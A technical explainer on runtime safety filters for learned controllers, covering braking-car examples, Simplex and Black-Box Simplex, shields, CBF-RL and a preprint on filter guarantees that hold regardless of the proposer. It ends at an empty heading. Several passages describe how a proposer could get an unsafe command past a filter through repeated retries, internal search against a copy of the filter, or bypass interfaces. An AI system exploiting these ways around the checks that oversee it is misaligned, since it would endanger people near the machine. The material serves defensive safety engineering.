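# Safety filters for learned controllers: permission before execution, forward-invariant sets and dependence on perception

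## Learned controllers and the state they act on

A safety filter is a separate component that approves, changes or replaces each command from a controller before a machine executes it. The controller or planner that issues the commands is called the proposer, and the argument that the machine is safe assumes nothing about how the proposer works internally. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what a proposer can be, including a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a planner built on a language model and a search program. Engineers have put filters into road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft and spacecraft, often under the name "run time assurance". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) attributes the growing interest partly to controllers that have become too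 complex for traditional verification methods.

### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, the controller computes a command from the measurements, and actuators such as motors and brakes carry it out. The machine's movement changes the measurements, and the loop repeats, usually many times a second.

Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s. Its state consists of the quantities that, together with the commands, determine how it will move. Two numbers suffice here: the gap *d* to the obstacle, in metres, and the speed *v*. The command *u* is the car's acceleration, which engine and brakes limit to between −5 and 5 m/s². The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes under a command:

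$$\dot d = -v, \qquad \dot v = u, \qquad -5 \le u \le 5.$$

The dot stands for a rate of change, so the gap shrinks at rate *v* and the speed changes at rate *u*. Under full braking, a car at speed *v* travels another *v*²/(2·5) metres before stopping. From 10 m/s, it stops after 100/10 = 10 m, which takes two seconds. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) works through a collision-avoidance example with the same dynamics and braking limit.

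In practice the controller acts on an estimate of the state, which software computes from sensor readings. A radar returns a distance with some error, and a camera returns an array of pixels, so the estimate may differ from the true state. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of learning robots, lists several reasons. Sensors run at different rates, with different noise and delay. An image can show an object's shape but leave its mass or friction uncertain. The world also keeps moving while the computer works. At 10 m/s, a reading that is a tenth of a second old overstates the car's gap by a metre.

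A policy is the function that turns a state estimate or raw sensor readings into a command. In a learned controller, this function is usually a neural network whose parameters are set by training. Reinforcement learning has the network issue commands, often in simulation, scores the results, and adjusts the parameters to raise the expected score. Imitation learning starts from recordings that pair each situation with the command an expert chose, and adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs are close to those commands.

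### Good averages and unfamiliar states

Both kinds of training optimise an average over the situations that came up, which constrains behaviour in rare situations very weakly. Suppose a controller chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the training situations, and situations of one kind make up a fraction *p* of them. Within that kind, the error rate can be as high as ε/*p*. If both fractions are 0.1%, the controller may choose wrongly every time in that kind of situation and still be right in 99.9% of training situations overall. If the situation never came up, *p* is zero and the average gives no bound. For example, if a braking controller's training drives always began to slow at 20 m, its training score doesn't measure what it does at 11 m.

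The controller's commands determine which states come next, so a small error moves the machine slightly off the expert's path, into states that the recordings cover less well, where the next error may be larger. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially fast. They proved that if a learner has only the recordings and does not know the dynamics, any smooth, deterministic imitator it produces still makes errors in execution that exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

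The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner has too little data to tell which system it faces. Each expert stabilises its own system and would destabilise the other. A policy that always outputs zero would keep both systems stable but imitate neither expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well destabilises one of the two systems.

This is a worst case, and it can sometimes be avoided. In the experiments of Simchowitz and colleagues, policies that commit to several commands at a time did much better, as did diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary with the state in complicated ways. Ordinary imitation also works if the expert's recordings cover the possible trajectories widely enough. If the dynamics may be unstable, however, then for some problems no method that learns from recordings alone avoids the exponential growth.

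Most of the recent evidence on how much this matters for current robots comes from vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output commands to a robot arm. They are usually tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks on which the best models succeed well over 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) made modest changes to the tasks, such as moving the camera or changing the arm's starting position, and recorded drops in success rate from 95% to below 30%.

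Newer models have improved on that test, though unevenly. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 87.8% of the altered trials and in 96.2% of those with a changed starting position, but in only 60.9% when the camera moves and 58.4% when the objects are elsewhere. Another model, evaluated in *RoboSeed* (2026), scores 96.75% on the standard tasks but only 60.77% from changed starting positions, the change that the first model handles best.

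In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks fixed and changed only the robot's set-up, including camera mounts, calibration, control rate and gripper-pad wear. Pooled over eight models, success fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the third of five severity levels and to 50.9% at the fifth. In a side experiment, adding 2 cm of noise to the state estimate used by the arm's low-level controller cut one model's success from 96% to 47%. Standard scores also do not predict which model will hold up under disturbance. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), two models that both reach 95.00% under clean conditions differ by 7.71 percentage points when disturbed.

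All of these numbers come from simulation and measure task completion. They are not accident rates, because a robot can fail to pick up a bowl without hitting anyone. They still make it hard to infer from a high score under one set of conditions that a controller will behave well under another.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a controller's failure rate is very low. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, *N* hours without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*N* per hour. In commercial aviation, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. Supporting a rate that low would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. For automated driving, Hess and colleagues cite estimates of hundreds of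 millions of miles of testing. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that test conditions match the conditions of use. Hess and colleagues note that rare, dangerous cases are expensive to collect and that real-world conditions drift away from any data set over time. A retrained network is also a different controller, so the count of failure-free hours has to restart.

### Proving things about a network inside its loop

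Formal verification tries to prove that a control loop starting anywhere in some region never enters a forbidden state. Verifiers can already handle large networks when they analyze the network separately from the rest of the loop. They take a box of possible inputs, carry linear upper and lower bounds through the layers, and split the problem into smaller pieces wherever the bounds are too loose. Graphics processors work on many pieces in parallel.

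A result of this kind bounds the command for a range of inputs, but it doesn't show where the machine will be after fifty commands, because each command changes the state from which the network computes the next. To cover the whole loop, a verifier has to chain a copy of the network and a copy of the dynamics for every time step. The simplest way is to enclose all states reachable after one step in a box and start the next step from that box. The box is almost always larger than the true set of reachable states, and the surplus carries over into every later step. Eventually the box may overlap a forbidden region that no real trajectory enters. The verifier then returns "inconclusive", which is neither proof of safety nor evidence of danger. More exact shapes and finer splitting reduce the surplus but take more computing time. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026)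 describes the same conflict between precision and scale, and notes that nonlinear dynamics make it worse.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability "the central obstacle" in *Closing the Loop*, and their benchmark results give an idea of where the limit lies. In one benchmark, similar to the braking car, a network with five layers of 20 units has to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead that brakes abruptly. Their tool certified five seconds of driving in half a second of computing time. In another, a network with three hidden layers of 64 units controls a quadrotor with twelve state variables, again over five seconds. Of the six tools compared on this benchmark, four gave inconclusive results and two do not support that type of network. By comparison, the robot model in *RoboSeed* contains a language model with about four billion parameters.

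A method that is fast on every system is unlikely to exist. Asymptotic stability means, roughly, that a system settles back to its resting point after a disturbance. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) restates the known result that deciding whether a loop has this property is in general NP-hard, even if the network consists of a single neuron. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so particular loops can still be easy to check, as the cruise controller was.

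*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists several obstacles to verifying neural networks, including scalability, the limited range of properties that one can express for a network, and the difficulty of building correct and useful models of the environment. "Brake whenever a pedestrian is in the road" is a clear requirement for a human driver, but verifying it for a network that takes pixels as input would require a formula for all images that contain a pedestrian in the road, and nobody has such a formula.

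### What remains to be decided for each command

A filter avoids most of this, because its designer no longer has to prove anything about the network. The filter has to determine whether the machine may execute a given command in a given state. The natural starting point is the allowed set, which contains all states that do not violate the safety requirement at that moment. For the car, these are the states with *d* ≥ 0, if stopping just against the obstacle is acceptable.

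Checking that the car stays in the allowed set for the next instant is not enough. Suppose the car is 10.5 m from the obstacle, moving at 10 m/s, and the proposer asks for *u* = 0 for a tenth of a second. The car coasts one metre and is still in the allowed set, but it needs 10 m to stop and has only 9.5 m left. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the obstacle about a second and a half later at 2.2 m/s. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, treats this delay between a command and its harm as the basic difficulty, and illustrates it with a car that steers wrongly for a fraction of a second and leaves the track only later, when no steering can prevent it. A filter therefore needs a smaller set within the allowed one, made up of states from which the car can be kept in the allowed set indefinitely.

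The calculation for the car also assumed the gap was known. If the estimated gap is 10.5 m but the true gap is 9.5 m, the same arithmetic gives a margin of half a metre when the car actually has half a metre too little room. Introductions to the subject often set this problem aside. Hess and colleagues assume a perfectly measurable state so that they can study disturbances in isolation, and Wabersich and colleagues assume continuous access to direct measurements of the state. Wan and colleagues instead distinguish a system's full physical history from the part a verifier can observe. What must a filter check before it approves a command, and what must it know to do so?

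## A separate filter that must approve each command

### One control cycle

The braking car is enough to show what a filter has to check. Suppose the car's software issues a new command every tenth of a second, the proposer is a neural network, and the fallback is full braking. (A fallback is a separately justified controller that takes over when the filter refuses a proposal.) The filter approves a command if full braking, begun a tenth of a second later, would still stop the car in time. Since the stopping distance from speed *v* is *v*²/10 metres, the condition is

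$$d' \ge \frac{v'^2}{10},$$

where *d*′ and *v*′ are the gap and speed that the filter predicts for the end of the cycle.

The car is 11.5 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and the proposer outputs a command to coast. The filter predicts that coasting will leave a gap of 10.5 m. Stopping would take 10 m, so the filter passes the command to the actuators unchanged. In the next cycle the proposer outputs the same command at 10.5 m, the distance at which coasting led to a collision in the earlier example. The filter rejects the command and brakes fully, and the car stops half a metre short of the obstacle.

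The filter also needs a rule for returning control to the proposer. Suppose it accepts the first proposal that passes the check, and the proposer keeps proposing to coast. The car then brakes for one second, coasts for a tenth of a second at 5 m/s, and brakes again until it just touches the obstacle. The safety condition holds throughout, but the ride is jerky and the car has used up its spare half metre. A designer can avoid this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for approving a command.

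To check a command, the filter needs the state estimate, the command itself and a model of how the car responds, including how hard it can brake. It does not need the confidence score that many networks output. If a designer used low scores to trigger the fallback, the car's safety would depend on the score being low whenever the command is dangerous. The designer would have to prove that about the network too, and a network may give equally high scores in states that its training never covered.

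### Three ways to intervene

According to Hobbs and colleagues, a filter must keep the system safe and, within that limit, change the proposed command as little as possible. Designs differ mainly in how the filter handles a command that fails the check, such as a command to coast at 10.5 m and 10 m/s.

The simplest response is to switch to the fallback, which here means −5 m/s². Alternatively, the filter can hold a list of possible actions and let the proposer choose among those that pass. If the car's options are −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 5 m/s², only −5 and −2.5 pass at this point, and −2.5 passes with just 6 mm to spare. A filter can also change the command as little as possible, by solving

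$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \,\in\, U_{\text{safe}}(x)} \lVert u - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 .$$

Here *x* is the state, *u*<sub>prop</sub> is the proposed command and *U*<sub>safe</sub>(*x*) is the set of commands that pass the check in that state. The formula picks the command in that set closest to the proposed one. For the car, the chosen command is about −2.47 m/s². Engineers often call this design an active set invariance filter.

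Switching is the easiest of these to justify, because the designer only has to show that one known behaviour is safe from the states where it may begin, but it is abrupt. Minimal changes are smoother but use up margin. After one cycle at −2.47 m/s², the car has no room to spare, and only full braking passes the check from then on. If the car had braked fully at once and kept braking, it would still have its half metre of margin, which could prevent a collision if the estimated gap was slightly too large.

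A filter that makes minimal changes may still contain a fallback. In the design of Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022), the filter adjusts each command so that the fallback could still bring the system into a region already known to be safe. The filter computes the fallback's path only to confirm that this is possible, and the fallback may never run.

### From Simplex to Black-Box Simplex

Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a way to safely upgrade the software of a running control system. Sha described it in a 2001 article, *Using simplicity to control complexity*. A complex proposer runs the system, but only within the region from which a simple, verified fallback can keep it safe. If a command would take the system out of that region, the fallback takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the original design the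 proposer then stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand.

In 2018 Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning and called the filter a "shield". Their method starts with a model that has finitely many states and actions, and a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what may happen over time. From these, a program works out in advance which actions are acceptable in each state. The shield can then either offer the learner only those actions or correct a bad choice after the learner makes it, both during training and in use. A car's gap and speed vary continuously, so a designer would first have to divide them into a finite number of cells.

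Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex works directly with continuous states. It adds an automatic return of control to the network and retrains the network while the fallback is driving. The network keeps proposing commands during this time, and the software simulates each one a step ahead instead of executing it. The result becomes a training sample, with a large penalty if the command would have taken the system outside the fallback's region.

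Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors that has to reach a target among twelve round obstacles. The rover drives at up to 0.8 m/s and can always stop within 0.2 m. The filter adds a safety distance of 0.2 m to this stopping distance, plus 0.01 m for what the sensors might miss between their lines of sight. It therefore rejects any command that would leave the rover at full speed less than 0.41 m from the nearest obstacle. It returns control only when the clearance is at least 0.81 m.

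In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the fallback took over in 456, and the network received about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then compared the network before and after retraining, without the filter, on the same 1,000 starting points. Runs with a command that the filter would have refused fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more samples of ordinary training helped less. The retrained network still needed the filter in the remaining eight runs, and because the obstacles stood in the same places in training and testing, the results do not show how well it would do with a different layout.

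All of these designs require an advance proof that the fallback is safe from every state in its region. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) write in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct way to construct such a fallback for nonlinear systems. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, or physical machines under software control.) They instead check the fallback's plans while the system runs.

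The filter always stores a plan, a sequence of commands that it has already found to be safe indefinitely if the system keeps repeating the last command. In each cycle, the proposer issues a command, and an unverified planner extends it into a plan meant to end somewhere safe. The filter simulates this new plan. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails or the simulation takes too long, the filter keeps the old plan. Either way, the filter executes the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the sequence.

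The safety proof is a short induction. The filter starts with a safe plan. In each cycle it either replaces that plan with another safe one or continues with what is left of it, and the remainder of a safe plan is safe. The proof assumes nothing about the proposer or the planner, so safety holds even if both are wrong. It does require the filter's simulation to correctly predict what each plan will do. A filter that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one that gives conditions under which the proposer keeps full control. The proposer's commands must always leave a safe plan available, the planner must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the filter must accept every safe plan.

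The larger experiment simulates groups of F-16s with 16 state variables per aircraft. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle, and the proposer sends each one straight across, so they would collide in the middle without avoidance. The planner uses neural networks that compress the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that researchers have mostly analysed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 ft of each other, far below the 500 ft threshold for a near mid-air collision. With the filter and a required separation of 1,500 ft, the closest approach was 1,602 ft.

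The filter also allowed more direct routes. With four aircraft, the minimum separation was 5,342 ft when the networks acted without the filter and 1,600 ft with it, because the filter overrode the direct routes only as much as needed to meet the separation requirement. With fifteen aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 ft. The filter could allow aircraft that close to the limit because it had their exact positions and predicted their motion with the same model used to fly them in the experiment. On real aircraft, a one-foot error in the measured separation could violate the requirement.

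Stored plans also help filters that make minimal changes. Such a filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and Mehmood and colleagues point out that at some step the problem may have no solution, or the numerical solver may perform poorly. A filter with a stored safe plan can then execute that plan instead.

### Conditions on the filter and its fallback

With a filter, engineers verify the filter instead of the network, so the filter has to be small enough to verify. For the car, it is a single inequality. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof doesn't get harder as the network grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the network. The proof still has to cover everything the filter relies on. With Black-Box Simplex, the designer doesn't have to prove anything about the fallback, but the simulator inside the filter must also be correct.

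The check must also finish before the command is due. Mehmood and colleagues bounded the future positions of seven simulated robots, allowing for sensor error, in about 1.5 milliseconds, and those robots act only every 0.3 seconds. Checking the aircraft takes much longer. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. The fifteen-aircraft test starts with every aircraft heading for the centre, and a ninety-degree turn at the strongest rate that the networks command takes half a minute. Simulating that half-minute for all fifteen aircraft, one after another, would take about eight seconds, but the filter decides every two seconds. A late check does not endanger the aircraft, because the filter continues with its stored plan, but the proposer's commands are not used until a check finishes in time. Real aircraft would need faster hardware or parallel computation.

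The fallback also has to work from the state in which it takes over. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop the way a car can, so the initial safe plan in the F-16 experiment is to fly in circles forever. In an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically, the fallback can only switch off the pump. That doesn't remove insulin the patient has already received, so the filter in Phan and colleagues' version has to refuse an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

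A fallback's strength can also change with conditions. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the car needs almost 17 m to stop from 10 m/s. A filter still set for 5 m/s² will approve coasting 11.5 m from the obstacle, when the car can no longer avoid it.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) applied two sections of MIL-HDBK-516C, the United States military's criteria for certifying aircraft as airworthy, to a neural controller behind a filter that makes minimal changes to its commands. The handbook assumes that engineers can verify the controller directly. The researchers found this impractical for a neural network under two criteria, one on software that contributes to hazards and one on the plan for verifying the whole system. For these, they replaced direct verification with a structured argument that the safety constraints hold even if the network's output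 is unsafe, because every command passes through the filter and the filter outputs only commands that satisfy the constraints.

For the hazard criterion, the argument covers only hazards that the constraints rule out. A filter that prevents an aircraft from hitting the ground provides no evidence about mid-air collisions. A filter with several constraints must be able to meet all of them at once, and Rowanhill and colleagues ask for a mathematical analysis of whether it can. For example, the hypothetical flight test in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) combines an envelope monitor with collision avoidance and a geofence, and a turn that satisfies one of these could violate another.

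Rowanhill and colleagues want other evidence besides the mathematical derivation: the authority's approval of each constraint, vehicle models that engineers have checked against more detailed simulations, documented limits on disturbances, known delays and an analysis of corner cases. The core of the argument is again an induction, which begins with the vehicle's present state satisfying the constraints, but on a real vehicle the filter has only an estimate of that state.

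*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this kind of filter the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers, and names the standard ASTM F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for it. Civil aviation authorities have so far asked for a lot of evidence about the network itself. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a concept paper in which the European regulator asks for measurable bounds on how well a network generalises and evidence that it behaves stably across all operating conditions, including edge cases. Hobbs and colleagues also do not think a filter should replace all confidence in the controller that proposes the commands.

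### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-documented filter in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, his F-16 fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him about his altitude and told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio, but he could not respond. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 ft above the ground. Unlike an alarm, which works only if someone acts on it, Auto GCAS can replace the pilot's command.

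The system takes the aircraft's position from GPS, compares its projected path with a digital terrain map, and starts a recovery at the last instant, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. Its designers made it wait until after a human pilot would have pulled up, so that it disturbs missions as little as possible.

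The laboratory counted ten aircraft and eleven pilots saved between the system's introduction in 2014 and a save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives a more recent total of twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that crashes of this kind account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy will now begin to install it on two more types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. These counts can't be used as a failure rate because they leave out crashes the system did not prevent and recoveries that were not needed.

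In all these cases a human pilot proposes the commands, and Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Its record shows that a filter with authority over a fast aircraft can work in daily service, but it is weaker evidence that one would work with a learned controller. A pilot rarely flies up to the limit at which the system acts, but a network trained for performance might do so constantly, and the filter would then have to intervene far more often.

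The sister system for preventing mid-air collisions shows how much a filter depends on the data it receives. Its algorithms passed flight tests in 2017, but in 2021 the laboratory still could not field it because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for exchanging their position and speed.

Hardware tests are smaller when a learned controller proposes the commands. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew drones that imitate spacecraft motion. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposed commands for an inspection task, and a filter enforced several limits on position and speed.

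### Training safety in instead

Even a well-trained controller can need a filter. Designers already discourage dangerous behaviour with a penalty in the training reward, but the penalty only changes the network's parameters during training. It can't stop a bad command once the machine is in use.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, make the strongest case for relying on training. During training they use both a penalty and a filter based on a control barrier function, a function of the state that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. The filter changes each unsafe command as little as possible to make it safe. The penalty applies to the network's original command, so the network learns to need fewer corrections. After training, Yang and colleagues run the network without the filter.

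They first tested this on a simulated robot that has to cross a flat area with obstacles to reach a goal, in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| Training | Filter kept in use | Filter removed or never used |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A network trained with a filter but no penalty did worse without the filter than a network trained with neither. It had apparently learned to rely on the filter's corrections. Phan and colleagues found the same with a simulated inverted pendulum. When they replaced bad commands during training and let the network learn only from the replacements, it issued an unrecoverable command in each of 1,000 test runs. It issued none when they penalised its own bad commands instead.

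Combined training did well, but removing the runtime filter still raised the share of failed runs from 1.0% to 7.3%. Adding the filter to training also improved little on the penalty alone in this test. Without a runtime filter, the success rates were 92.7% for combined training and 91.9% for the penalty alone, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 layouts. The difference was clearer when Yang and colleagues trained with random disturbances to the robot's motion, with success rates of 91.7% and 87.6%.

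Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed stairs with 30 cm steps, where a robot trained without their method stumbled. They give good reasons for leaving the filter out. A humanoid has little computing time to spare, and its state estimate is noisy, so a filter might correct the wrong commands. A network that has learned from noisy observations can do better than a filter that treats a bad estimate as accurate.

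Removing the filter removes the guarantee for each command. A filter with a correct model and state estimate rules out unsafe commands in every state it covers, including states that never came up in training. Without it, safety again depends on how the network performed in training and testing, where averages can hide individual failures. The hardware trials are demonstrations and do not establish a failure rate. The robot also still depends on perception, since it locates obstacles with a depth camera and treats each one as a cylinder.

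Where a filter is feasible, the results favour using both, because combined training with the filter left in place had the highest success rate. But it is hard to see how a filter could have worked on the stairs. The safety condition in training depended on the distance between the robot's foot and the next step, which is known exactly in simulation. The real robot climbed using feedback from its joints, without any terrain sensing, so it had no direct measurement of that distance for a filter to check.

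## When the guarantee does not depend on the proposer

If the safety argument for a machine assumes nothing about its neural network, engineers should be able to retrain or replace the network without redoing the argument. This would be a big practical advantage, since developers may update a learned controller much more often than anyone could recertify the whole machine. In a draft preprint of September 2026, Wan and colleagues work out when the claim is true. The preprint begins with a common kind of filter for which the claim is false. It contains no experiments, but its main proof is short and easy to check.

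### Retries and false acceptances

Suppose a filter tests each command separately, for example with a learned score or a few random simulations, and wrongly accepts any given unsafe command with probability 5%. After a refusal the proposer may try a different command, and the machine executes the first one that passes. In the example of Wan and colleagues, all the available commands happen to be unsafe, and the filter tests each one against a separate noisy measurement, so its errors are independent. It refuses all of the first *k* commands with probability 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>. The probability that at least one unsafe command passes is therefore

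$$1-(1-0.05)^k ,$$

which is 1 − 0.599 ≈ 40% for ten tries and 1 − 0.077 ≈ 92% for fifty. The 5% figure is still correct for any command chosen in advance, but the machine executes whichever command happens to pass. The proposer doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen. It only has to keep trying.

The result changes if the errors are dependent. If the filter's errors always occur together, the probability of at least one error stays at 5% after ten tries. If no two errors occur together, the probabilities add up to 50% after ten tries and 100% after twenty. A designer who knows nothing about the dependence has to assume this worst case.

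The braking car's errors do occur together, because its filter checks every command against the same estimated gap. If the car is moving at 10 m/s and the estimated gap is 10.5 m but the true gap is 10.2 m, the filter accepts every acceleration up to −2.47 m/s², although only those up to −3.98 m/s² are safe. More tries make the proposer more likely to hit on a command between the two limits, even though they don't make the estimate worse.

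Retries are also most dangerous in states that leave few safe options, because a smaller share of the proposals is safe. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for language models that generate several answers and submit one that a checker accepts. Applied to a filter that accepts all safe commands and 5% of unsafe ones, with unlimited retries, the formula implies that about 5% of executed commands are unsafe if half of the proposals are safe, and 83% if only one in a hundred is safe. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models' answers to mathematical problems, where accepted answers were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts.

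Robots already select among candidate commands in this way. In *DiVeR* (2026), a vision-language-action model generates several short sequences of actions, and the robot executes the one that a learned verifier scores highest. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) draws five actions from such a model, generates sixteen variants and uses a verifier to select one. These verifiers score how well an action serves the task, so they are not safety filters, but selection can exploit their errors too. Kwok and colleagues found that an earlier verifier, V-GPS, chose worse actions when given more than eight candidates. Their own verifier's choices did not get worse with up to 64 candidates, although the test states came from the same data set as its training examples.

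### Certifying a set of commands

One remedy is to limit the number of tries and divide the permitted error among them. With ten tries and an error probability of at most 0.5% each, the total is at most 5%, even if the errors are dependent. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses this approach for AI systems that repeatedly select improved versions of themselves. It also shows how voting can lower the error of each try. If a verifier wrongly accepts a bad candidate at most a third of the time, and its errors come from fresh randomness in every vote, a majority of 97 votes per candidate keeps the total error over ten candidates below 5%.

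Voting doesn't help if the error comes from a bad sensor reading, because every vote uses the same reading. Separate judges can also share errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematical problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Limiting the number of tries doesn't limit search inside the proposer. A planner with the sensor readings and a copy of the filter could test thousands of commands internally and submit only one that passes.

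Wan and colleagues instead require the filter to certify a whole set of commands at once. Let *U*<sub>safe</sub>(*x*) be the commands that are safe in the true state *x*, meaning that the fallback can still keep the machine safe after any of them. Let *Û* be the set of commands that the filter will accept in the current cycle, given its sensor readings. The designer has to bound the probability that *Û* contains any unsafe command:

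$$P\big(\hat U \not\subseteq U_{\text{safe}}(x)\big) \le \alpha .$$

In the retry example with fifty commands, this probability is 92%, even though the false acceptance rate for each command is 5%. The filter doesn't have to list the set. For the car, the set is a range of accelerations, and the filter only has to compute its upper end.

This condition is enough to limit the risk from proposals. The machine executes a proposal only if it lies in *Û*, so it can't execute an unsafe one if *Û* contains no unsafe command. The probability of executing an unsafe proposal is therefore at most α, whatever the proposer does.

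The condition is also necessary. Consider a proposer that has access to both the true state and *Û*. Whenever *Û* contains an unsafe command, the proposer submits that command and the filter accepts it. Otherwise, it submits a fixed default command, which is safe if it is in *Û* and is replaced by the fallback if it is not. An unsafe command is therefore executed exactly when *Û* contains one, so no smaller bound can hold for all proposers.

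Real networks don't know the true state, and a particular network might rarely propose the commands that the filter wrongly accepts. A designer could try to use this to prove a lower risk, but the proof would apply only to that network, and engineers would have to repeat it after every retraining. Whether a filter can achieve a small α and still accept useful commands depends on what its sensors can distinguish. A second theorem in the preprint addresses this dependence.

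### From one command to a whole run

Safety over a whole run also depends on the fallback. Let α<sub>*t*</sub> be the bound for cycle *t*, and let η be a bound on the probability that the argument for the fallback fails, for instance because the brakes are weaker than the designer assumed. Wan and colleagues prove that, for every proposer,

$$P(\text{safety violation within } T \text{ cycles}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t + \eta .$$

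Suppose that every certified set in a run contains only safe commands and the argument for the fallback holds. In each cycle, the machine either executes a safe proposal, which leaves the fallback able to take over, or switches to the fallback in a state where it works, so no violation can occur. A violation therefore requires that a certified set contain an unsafe command or that the argument for the fallback fail, and its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of these failures. This bound doesn't depend on any property of the proposer, so engineers can replace the proposer even in the middle of a run. In the original Simplex design, with an exactly known state and a fixed switching rule, the α terms are zero and only η remains.

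An early false acceptance can make the fallback fail later in the run. If the filter wrongly lets the car coast at 10.5 m, for example, full braking can't stop it in the remaining 9.5 m. The argument for the fallback therefore covers only runs in which all earlier certified sets were correct.

A filter can certify unsafe commands without the machine ever having an accident. If the car's brakes actually deliver 6 m/s², it can stop from 10 m/s in 8.3 m, and the same mistake causes no accident. For this reason, Wan and colleagues claim only that their condition is necessary for a bound on executed unsafe proposals, not that it is necessary for the safety of the run.

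### Direct paths and waived checks

The proof assumes that the proposer can reach the actuators only through the filter. Suppose a test interface left on after development lets the proposer's command bypass the filter in one cycle out of a thousand. At ten cycles a second, the machine could then execute an unsafe command every 100 seconds on average, however good the filter is, because the proof places no limit on how often the proposer's commands are unsafe. The theorem also covers only a single filter. If separate filters control the steering and the brakes, for example, the risk has to be recalculated for the combination.

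Skipping the safety check when the network reports high confidence might save computing time, but a network that always reports high confidence would then never be checked. Ordinary overconfidence after retraining would be enough to let actions bypass the check. Confidence can still be useful for choosing between actions. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a robot policy that draws several actions and uses its own confidence to pick one, which raised its success rate on a range of tasks.

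A filter can still use information from the proposer as long as that information can't add unsafe commands to the certified set. For instance, the filter may restrict the set to commands the proposer has suggested, since this only removes options. Black-Box Simplex accepts whole plans from an unverified planner, which is harmless as long as the filter correctly simulates each plan before storing it.

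### How the risk grows over time

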